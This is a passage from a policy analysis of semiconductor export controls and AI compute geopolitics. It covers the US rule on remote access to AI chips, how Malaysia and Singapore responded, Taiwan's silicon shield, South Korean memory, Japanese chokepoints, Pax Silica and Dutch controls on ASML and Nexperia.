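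BIS decides on licences for these customers case by case, so the rule doesn't ban renting to Chinese companies outright. The rule also exempts recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video in a social media app. This exemption may be hard to police, because the same chips can also train a language model and an operator often can't see what a customer is computing.

The rule finally removed the Diffusion Rule from the books, along with its control on exporting model weights. Licence requirements for advanced AI chips now look broadly like this:

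| Where the chips are going | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes |
| A company based in one of those countries, wherever it operates | Yes |
| Countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover national security and missile concerns | Generally yes |
| The five countries with a diversion risk | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the seller files reports |
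| A data centre anywhere that serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Yes |
| Most other countries | No |

The UAE has its own arrangement, with a licence requirement and a list of exempt buyers.

Some chips can also go to China directly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering licences case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits. The November rule therefore matters most for newer chips, which Chinese companies can't legally import and had only been able to rent.

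### Who will enforce it

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it didn't write.

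The Commerce Department had resisted the restrictions for some time, according to a CNN report relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for them. Commerce holds the enforcement powers, so it will decide how strictly to apply a rule it didn't want. Without changing the text, it could approve most applications, leaving the rule with little effect, or refuse nearly all of them.

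Operators also have reason to worry about their past deployments. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes several contestable statements about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. BIS could now take a different view of what a company did in reliance on the 2009 opinion.

### What Malaysia and Singapore gain, and what Washington suspects

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports 123.5 billion ringgit, roughly $30 billion, for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the money goes on computing equipment, nearly all of which Malaysia would import, so much of the total does not stay in the country. Malaysia keeps the construction work, power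 sales and taxes, and gains a stronger claim to be a technology centre.

Singapore has little land or spare power and paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, which helped send the business to neighbouring Johor. Singapore benefits less from hosting data centres than from companies putting their regional headquarters and signing their contracts there. Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 percent. Large firms often handle their billing in one place, so the difference isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell where the chips went.

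American officials suspect that companies in both countries have passed restricted chips on to China. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major buyer of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice departments began investigating it in 2024. In November 2026, Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over his department's reluctance to designate the company a potential security threat. President Trump defended the delay by saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". By that account, diplomacy with Beijing affected the timing, so the delay is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

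Malaysia has found some illegal trade itself. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers with AI chips worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers were bound for another place in Asia, and Malaysian law requires a permit for such re-exports. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the seizure included about 580 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than a thousand times as large, though those chips took many routes.

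### How the two governments responded

Two days after the release of the new American rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply and that his ministry would notify 117 approved projects once Washington had formally explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government also began reviewing past chip shipments with help from customs, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

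Johari then complained that Malaysia lacked the information to do what Washington wanted. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. His complaint is partly fair, because the sellers and the American government hold much of the information about customers. But Malaysia runs its own customs service and approves the data centres, so it could require operators to declare their chips.

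Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that he accepts American conditions on American companies' investments, but not conditions that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He compared this to a Saudi oil investor who wants the oil sent to Saudi Arabia for processing. His example concerned making chips in Malaysia, not renting out computing power there, and he didn't say whether Malaysian data centres should be free to serve Chinese customers.

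Singapore has been less openly defiant, and says it works closely with the United States to stop companies from exploiting the country, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Singapura bendung penyelewengan penghantaran cip* (2026). In early 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Its ministers said at the time that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies that used deception to get around them. Singapore can therefore help American investigators by enforcing its own fraud law, without accepting that the United States may decide whom its companies sell to.

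Neither position changes much for a data centre. The November rule binds the chip seller and the operator, so even if Malaysia welcomes a Chinese tenant, the operator will need an American licence to serve it. BIS also says it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion", and lists import restrictions and a lower export status among the possible consequences for their countries.

The rule reversed the usual hold-up problem, because the supplier state changed the terms after Malaysian developers had sunk money into land, buildings and grid connections. Lenders saw this danger while the new controls were still only a possibility. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports bankers' estimates that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped by 13 November. On 6 December, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysian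 PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) that Anwar had told two ministers to meet chipmakers, because tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, and that he had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister.

The licensing rules may favour American companies. Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, can import advanced chips without a licence if the sellers file monthly reports, while a Malaysian rival has to apply for one and wait. Google would still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Over time, the difference in treatment should put more of Malaysia's computing power under operators subject to American courts and agencies.

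### Trusted hands or Chinese suppliers?

Supporters of the rule argue that export controls on chips make little sense if companies barred from buying the chips can rent them in a nearby country. In the CNN report, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the first "good-faith effort" in eighteen months to close the gaps in the controls. Opponents of broad controls argue that host countries that can't count on American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that the United States will lose sales and influence over how countries use the technology.

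The evidence on supply favours the supporters for now. In the study by Richardson and colleagues, every AI project whose chips were known used American designs. China makes too few advanced chips for its own companies, which is why they rent chips abroad and why there is a market for smuggled ones. The halted loans also support this view, since lenders would have had less reason to stop if developers could have switched to Huawei, but the lenders may only have been waiting for the final rule.

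In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day later. Opponents of the controls can cite the announcement as a sign of interest in Chinese chips, while supporters can cite the withdrawal as a sign of how much Malaysia fears losing American ones. BIS had already warned that month that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American law, because Huawei probably depended on American technology to make them. The foreign direct product rule thus gives Washington a legal claim over these chips too, although it would struggle to enforce that claim against a defiant government.

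SIA's warning is weaker evidence than it seems, because its members sell the chips and it was writing about the Diffusion Rule, which capped purchases even by countries with no Chinese customers. The November rule addresses part of SIA's complaint by setting a minimum cluster size and exempting one common use. But another part applies again because, under the five-country requirement, a Malaysian hospital group that wants advanced chips to serve its own patients now needs a licence too.

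Chinese suppliers could still enter the Malaysian market through Chinese tenants. Mustaffa reports that the Malaysian projects most at risk are those that depend on AI demand from Chinese firms. If such a firm can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Johor, it could install Huawei chips in the empty building, and Anwar has said he won't stop Chinese companies from investing. But for the next few years, sending Huawei chips to Malaysia would leave fewer for China, which is already short of them.

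## What do Taiwan, South Korea and Japan want?

All three want American protection, low tariffs on their exports and a lasting place in the AI industry. They differ most over China. Taiwan fears a Chinese invasion, South Korean companies own expensive factories in China, and Japan sells China much of the machinery for its chip plants. Each is a supplier state, so its decisions can slow the building of data centres in countries that have no dealings with it.

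Industry estimates, mostly from 2025, put their shares of the world market roughly as follows:

| Country | What it supplies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chips made to other firms' designs | TSMC alone: about 70% of revenue |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix 57%, Samsung 22% |
| Japan | Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits | About 90% |
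| Japan | Machines that apply and develop photoresist | Tokyo Electron: about 90% |
| Japan | Silicon wafers | About half |

TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory has probably grown since late 2025, because the company began shipping a new generation in February 2026.

### Have they ever cut anyone off?

Japan and Taiwan have both used their position against another country, with poor results. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, citing security reasons. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three, fell by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2020. But the Korean factories kept running, and the South Korean government paid local firms to develop substitutes. By the time Japan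 lifted the restrictions in 2023, its suppliers had lost some of their Korean business.

In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, after South Africa asked for talks.

Using this power against the United States would be much harder. TSMC and the Korean memory makers rely on American software and machines, and all three governments rely on American forces. The three countries also need one another. If Japan withheld photoresist, it would shut down factories in Taiwan and South Korea long before it affected any American data centre. More realistically, a government that disliked an agreement on compute could be slow to license exports, share factory records or admit inspectors, without announcing an embargo.

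### Taiwan's silicon shield

Craig Addison, a journalist who covered the chip industry, popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000. The term refers to the argument that China won't attack Taiwan because its economy needs Taiwanese chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because the American economy needs them too.

Bloomberg's economists estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output, largely because of lost chips. They put the loss at about 17 percent of output for China and 7 percent for the United States.

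The second claim has some official support. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, a consultancy's analysis, notes that the US National Security Strategy makes deterring a war over Taiwan a priority and links this to the island's dominance in semiconductors. The strategy also mentions nearby sea lanes, which would matter to Washington even if Taiwan made no chips.

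The first claim has become weaker. American rules already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less of that supply in a war than it would have in 2020. China still buys many other chips from Taiwan. More importantly, the Chinese Communist Party claimed Taiwan decades before the island had a chip industry. A leader who sees unification as a matter of national survival may accept a deep recession to achieve it.

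China would also be unlikely to capture a working industry. TSMC's factories need constant supplies and engineering help from Japan, the United States and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable. That removes one motive for attacking, but it also lets the United States deny China working factories without defending the island. Two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the factories itself, though the threat would not help the people of Taiwan if it failed to deter an invasion.

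Perhaps the most serious problem for Taipei is that American dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a reason to end that dependence. The more alarmed American officials are about losing the chips, the harder they push TSMC to build in Arizona. China has not invaded since 2000, but this is weak evidence that the chips deter it, since American forces, the difficulty of crossing the strait and China's other priorities could also explain it. The chips probably make American help more likely, but it is much less clear that they would deter Beijing if it concluded that the United States would stay out.

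### Which processes can leave the island

Taiwan tries to slow the loss of its advantage by keeping TSMC's best technology at home. In November 2025 a senior official at its science council described the policy as "N-2", meaning factories abroad must be at least two generations behind the leading process in Taiwan. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025. The 5-nanometre family is two generations behind those chips (3 nanometres is one behind) and includes the 4-nanometre chips that TSMC already makes in Arizona.

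TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona from 2027. Whether that complies with Taiwan's rule depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's next process, A16, is partly an improved version of its 2-nanometre one. If Taiwanese officials count A16 as a new generation, the Arizona plant can open on time. If they don't, the plant may have to wait or get an exception. The government can therefore apply the rule more loosely without changing it, which is useful when Washington is asking for faster transfers.

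Even a modern plant in Arizona will fall behind within a few years if the engineers who develop each new process stay in Taiwan. So the rule does more to keep plants in Taiwan ahead of Taiwanese companies' plants abroad than to stop the United States from having a large supply of chips that are good enough for most AI.

### The 2026 trade terms

In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States agreed on tariffs and investment, and in February they signed a fuller trade agreement. The US Department of Commerce says the deal will drive a "massive reshoring" of the American chip industry. The main terms were:

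- The United States cut its tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent.
- Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American chip production, energy and AI, including money that TSMC had already promised.
- Taiwan's government would guarantee up to another $250 billion of credit for its companies' American projects.
- Chipmakers that build in the United States could bring in a quota of chips free of any tariffs imposed on national-security grounds.

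The quota depends on the size of the American plant. A company building a plant that can process 100,000 wafers a month, for example, may import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers a month without paying the chip tariff. Once the plant opens, the limit falls to 150,000. If the company then sells everything the plant makes in the United States and uses its full quota, its American customers get the equivalent of 250,000 wafers a month, 40 percent of it made locally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also set a goal of 40 percent, but he meant moving that share of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led the negotiations, called a shift on that scale impossible.

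In February the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's country-by-country tariffs did not authorise them, which made the 15 percent rate worth less to Taiwan. The tariffs on chips rest on a different law, so the quota kept its value. Taiwan still has good reason to honour the investment promises, because it needs American weapons and diplomatic support that no trade agreement guarantees.

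Taipei also wants relief from double taxation, which discourages Taiwanese firms from investing in the United States, and help against economic pressure from China. Officials discussed both in Washington on 27 January, according to Taipei Times (2026).

### What a deal without Taiwan could cost it

The United States and China could negotiate limits on AI computing power without Taiwan, and probably would, even though Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the chips that such limits would cover. China regards Taiwan as a province and would object to its signing a treaty. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan and makes agreements with it through nominally private offices.

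Talks between Trump and Xi Jinping already worry Taipei. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits Trump's visit to Beijing in May with helping to make the two countries' dealings on AI more pragmatic. According to China's foreign ministry, Xi said at another summit in September that he hoped the United States would hold to a "correct position" of opposing Taiwanese independence. Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition (2026) reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry accused Beijing of distorting the facts and said China had no right to represent Taiwan's people. Washington has long said it "does not support" independence. Trump could change that to "opposes" without giving up chips or money, so it would be easy to trade for Chinese concessions on AI.

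Taiwan would also bear much of the economic cost. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in more than half of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If the two powers agreed to halve the number of new AI chips, they would halve the output of TSMC's most profitable factories. They could compensate the company but would have no obligation to do so.

Inspections would also be difficult. The packaging plants in Taiwan that handle nearly all advanced AI chips would be an obvious place to check that neither side was breaking an agreement. China would probably want its own inspectors there, or at least access to the chip counts. But Taiwan could hardly accept Chinese officials inside its most important factories, and China might refuse to rely on figures from a government it doesn't recognise.

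A deal could strengthen or weaken Taiwan's silicon shield. If it slowed the growth of American computing power, Washington would need Taiwan's chips somewhat less urgently. If it let China buy advanced chips from TSMC again, China would have more to lose from a war. An agreement that eased tension between the two powers would also make Taiwan safer, regardless of its effect on chips. Taipei fears that it can't judge or influence these effects from outside, and that others will decide how much risk it should take.

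### South Korea's memory and its factories in China

High-bandwidth memory is a vertical stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the stack delivers it far faster than ordinary memory can. A modern AI chip is close to useless without this memory. Counterpoint Research estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 the two Korean firms supplied 79 percent of it and the American company Micron supplied the other 21 percent. Even if Micron doubled its output, the increase would replace only about a quarter of what the Korean firms supplied.

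South Korea has less freedom to use this position than the figures suggest. Since December 2024, American export controls have covered its sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The United States also has power over South Korean companies' factories in China, because they need American equipment and spare parts. SK Hynix makes roughly 40 percent of its main type of memory at Wuxi, and Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory at Xi'an.

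In 2023 Washington gave the two companies open-ended permission to supply these plants. In August 2025 it announced that it would end this permission, which it later replaced with approvals for 2026 alone. The Commerce Department said it intended to let the plants keep operating but not expand or upgrade their technology. The companies had already spent tens of billions of dollars on the plants, so they face a hold-up problem with two governments. China controls the land and the workers, and the United States controls what the plants need to keep running. A plant that can't upgrade loses value every year, even if neither government takes further action.

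Seoul therefore wants permissions that last longer than a year and protection against worse tariff terms than its competitors get. It promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. In a joint statement in November 2025, Washington said that chip tariffs on South Korea would be no less favourable than those in any later deal covering at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant a deal with Taiwan. Two months later, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on other Korean goods from 15 to 25 percent because South Korea's parliament had not yet passed the legislation for the investment pledge.

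China can retaliate as well. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, Beijing discouraged tourism to the country and closed most of the Chinese stores of Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land. Seoul has good reason to prefer an arrangement between the United States and China to a contest that forces it to keep choosing sides, as long as the arrangement doesn't cut demand for memory chips too sharply.

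### Why South Korea wants to be a host too

South Korea's government wants the country to do more than supply parts. Asia Times describes a December 2025 strategy to become the world's second-largest semiconductor power and rely less on memory chips. The strategy includes ten new chip factories and a tenfold expansion of chip design firms.

Large data centres at home are part of the same ambition. SK Group and Amazon are building a 100-megawatt site at Ulsan, which they hope to expand to a gigawatt. OpenAI has signed preliminary agreements for sites with SK and Samsung. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and four large companies. Those chips would need about 480 megawatts of power if they were installed in racks like those G42 bought for Abu Dhabi.

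Building a data centre takes 16 months longer in South Korea than in the United States. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, a delay that long would cost an American site roughly $730 million, or about 7 percent of its value. But cloud prices are higher in South Korea, and if customers actually paid them, a site would be worth nearly 40 percent more. A building boom would probably erase this advantage by bringing prices down, but it helps explain why foreign companies tolerate the wait.

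A host that also makes memory chips has more bargaining power than Norway or the UAE. If a foreign tenant threatened to leave, South Korea could offer it early access to scarce memory. SK and Samsung would have to agree, though, and they would lose money if they favoured small domestic sites over large American buyers.

### Japan's less visible chokepoints

Japan makes few AI chips, but its firms make materials and equipment that every advanced chip factory uses. These include photoresist, wafers, Ajinomoto's insulating film (found in the base of nearly all high-performance processors) and Lasertec's machines for inspecting the most advanced printing masks. Photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers can't stockpile years' worth of it. Tokyo also has unusual influence over JSR, one of the main photoresist producers, because a government-backed fund bought the company in 2024.

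In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in line with American and Dutch controls. The rules do not name a target, but China is not among the 42 friendly countries and territories for which exporters can use simpler procedures. The controls left much trade untouched, and about 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 still came from China, mostly for making older kinds of chip.

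Japan fears both Chinese retaliation and a war over Taiwan, which is about 110 kilometres from Japan's westernmost island. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for using its armed forces. China responded with a travel warning, a halt to seafood imports and, in January 2026, a ban on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. Japanese manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths, so Tokyo can't tighten its own export controls without considering what China might withhold.

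At home, Japan is spending heavily to rebuild a chip industry that once led the world. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with government money, made its first trial 2-nanometre transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025 and plans mass production in the 2027 financial year. Planned public support for the company is almost 3 trillion yen, about $19 billion, but it still has to show that it can make such chips reliably and find enough buyers. TSMC's subsidised plant in Kumamoto is a safer investment, and TSMC said in February 2026 that it planned to make 3-nanometre chips at a second plant there. Making chips at home would protect Japan if it lost its supply from Taiwan, but it also gives Taiwan another reason to worry that Japan might need it less.

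The government has also subsidised AI data centres run by Japanese firms such as Sakura Internet, and SoftBank is converting a former television-screen factory near Osaka into one. Amazon promised in 2024 to invest 2.26 trillion yen in its Japanese cloud business by 2027. Tokyo seems willing to let foreign companies in, but it wants some computing power that a foreign government can't switch off.

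Japan has asked Washington for chip tariffs no higher than any other country's, and it promised $550 billion of investment as part of that bargain. It also wants a share of foreign sales. In June 2026, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a text on AI cooperation that includes exploring ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. That interest could conflict with a US-China agreement that limited how much computing power other countries may have, because Japan would lose customers it has only just begun to seek.

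### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried to bring these interests together in Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the group. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he argued that America's opponents were using other countries' dependence on them "as a leash".

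Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). They were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. However, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts the Netherlands and the UAE among the founders, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* refers to eleven signatory states.

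Pax Silica grew quickly. By the June 2026 summit it included 20 countries and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Thirty-five governments signed a looser declaration on AI opportunity. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but he considers it the best-placed forum of its kind.

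Taiwan's position in Pax Silica is awkward. In December 2025 the State Department made it a "guest contributor", together with the EU, Canada and the OECD (Chen, Wu and Gorin, *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*). Helberg denied that this sidelined Taiwan and said it was "at the table" for the sessions on chips (Focus Taiwan, 2025). In January 2026 Taiwan signed a separate statement endorsing the group's principles. It attended the June summit, still as a non-signatory (TechNews, 2026). Taiwan thus accepts the commitments and takes part in the discussions, but other governments don't have to risk provoking Beijing by signing a document alongside it.

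### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), following the *Financial Times*, counted nine governments. But the State Department's release, as relayed in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

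The signatories agreed to identify and protect two kinds of assets. One is sensitive technology, including materials, software, know-how and manufacturing capacity, whose theft or transfer to a hostile actor could bring military advantage or undue economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, where disruption, hostile control or exposure of data could do serious harm. The signatories call protecting these assets "a shared endeavour" and ask governments to enforce their own rules more firmly. They also propose five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and the security of AI itself.

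These terms do not require Japan to refuse any particular sale or South Korea to give up any factory in China, and each government would still decide what counts as sensitive. How much the terms matter will depend on the working groups and on whether Washington starts to make compliance a condition for chips and tariff relief. For now, the declaration publicly commits Seoul and Tokyo to a principle that the United States already enforces through its export controls.

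Taiwan, the Netherlands and the EU did not sign the pact, so it lacks the main manufacturer of AI chips and the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Its signatories include three states that host or plan to host foreign data centres, the UAE, Qatar and Singapore. If the United States and China ever agreed to put Chinese computing power in one of them, the host would have to reconcile that agreement with its promise to keep critical systems out of hostile hands. Japan and South Korea might also object if Washington relaxed controls for Beijing's benefit after pressing them to adopt those same controls at some cost.

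China objected the next day. Asked whether the declaration would affect a coming meeting between Xi and Trump, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026). On the meeting itself, she said only that the two sides were in contact. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, more bluntly accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

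The complaint has some force, because the group excludes China and its founders want to compete with China. But China restricts exports of rare earths and has used trade to punish South Korea and Japan, which is a large part of why those two countries joined. Mao's mild answer may be more informative than the complaint, because it suggests Beijing did not think a non-binding declaration was worth a quarrel just before a summit.

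## What do the Netherlands and the European Union want?

The Netherlands wants to decide for itself which sales of chipmaking machines are unsafe, and to continue the rest. The European Union wants more computing power within its borders and less exposure to American cloud companies. Neither can put much pressure on Washington, because Europe still relies on the United States for defence, cloud services and AI chips.

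### Why ASML is a chokepoint

Chip factories print circuits with light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the finest detail it can print in one exposure follows a simple rule:

finest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. In a very good factory, k is about 0.3. ASML, based in Veldhoven, makes deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines that use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. Its standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33.

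DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

A factory without EUV can get finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made "7-nanometre" chips this way (the names of chip generations no longer match any physical size). But every extra exposure takes time and ruins more chips.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, which cost around $200 million or more each. A laser makes the EUV light by hitting about 50,000 drops of molten tin a second. Mirrors from Zeiss in Germany steer the light, because glass lenses would absorb it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

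Dutch control over this chokepoint is incomplete. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, which helps the US government claim authority over the machines. But the machines need ASML's engineers and spare parts for as long as they run, so the company knows where they are and whether they work. That knowledge would be very useful for checking an agreement on chip production.

### How The Hague came to restrict exports

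In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in mid-2019 the government let the licence lapse. It has never let an EUV machine go to China, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

The Netherlands next restricted the older DUV machines. In January 2023 it agreed with the United States and Japan to restrict chip technology, but the three countries did not publish the details. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that the trade minister did not mention China in her letter to parliament announcing the Dutch controls that March. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i and later DUV models.

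A month later Washington went further on its own and restricted two less advanced models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with two licensing systems. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the same restriction, so ASML would now apply to The Hague rather than Washington for export licenses for these models. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that American rules allowed the switch. Chinese buyers gained little, so the Dutch presumably cared a good deal about who made the decision.

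In April 2025 the Dutch government widened its export controls again, reportedly to cover measuring and inspection equipment (Tom's Hardware, *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*). But in May 2026 it opposed the MATCH Act, an American bill that would press the Netherlands to restrict maintenance of ASML machines in China, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026).

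A maintenance ban would be harsher than a sales ban because it would affect factories that have already paid for their machines. Without service, a lithography machine gradually loses accuracy. This is why the bill appeals to Washington, since refusing to sell new machines does not affect the hundreds China has already bought. China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, and buyers elsewhere might also wonder whether a future government would withdraw service from them.

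### What happened when the Dutch acted alone

Nexperia, a chip company in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese company on the American Entity List, owns it. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended that list to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, which would have included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions if they endangered Europe's supply of chips.

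Nexperia's European managers had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In October the chamber suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and temporarily transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the judiciary's account of a later ruling, says that a Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares and has lost only its majority of the votes. It adds that the minister's order played no role in the court's decision.

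China responded on 4 October 2025 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The company made most of its wafers in Europe, but about 70 percent of its shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan that packaged and tested the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. In November, China exempted chips for civilian use and Karremans suspended his order. Washington also suspended its ownership rule for a year as part of a truce with Beijing, but the Dutch were still left with a divided company.

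The Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation in February 2026. It found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, cut the powers of European managers and stopped honouring agreements with the economy ministry. These findings suggest that the Dutch had reasons for concern beyond American sanctions. Wingtech considers its treatment discrimination against a Chinese investor.

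The cost to Nexperia has been high. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company lost control of five subsidiaries in late 2025. The resulting $1.18 billion in losses equals almost three years of its operating income before one-off items. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants.

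Dutch and Chinese courts have issued conflicting orders. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw two claims it had brought in Dongguan and to stop obstructing the search for new investors. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech will appeal and considers the ruling void in China, where a court has frozen 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of Nexperia's assets.

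The Dutch government could take control of the company's votes within days but had no way to make a plant in Dongguan ship chips. Any small state that uses emergency powers against a foreign-owned firm has the same problem if a vital stage of production takes place in the owner's country. ASML is better protected because it assembles its most advanced machines in Veldhoven, although China could still withhold rare earths that ASML's suppliers need.

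### Europe's American clouds

Three foreign companies hold more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The share of European providers fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has barely changed since.

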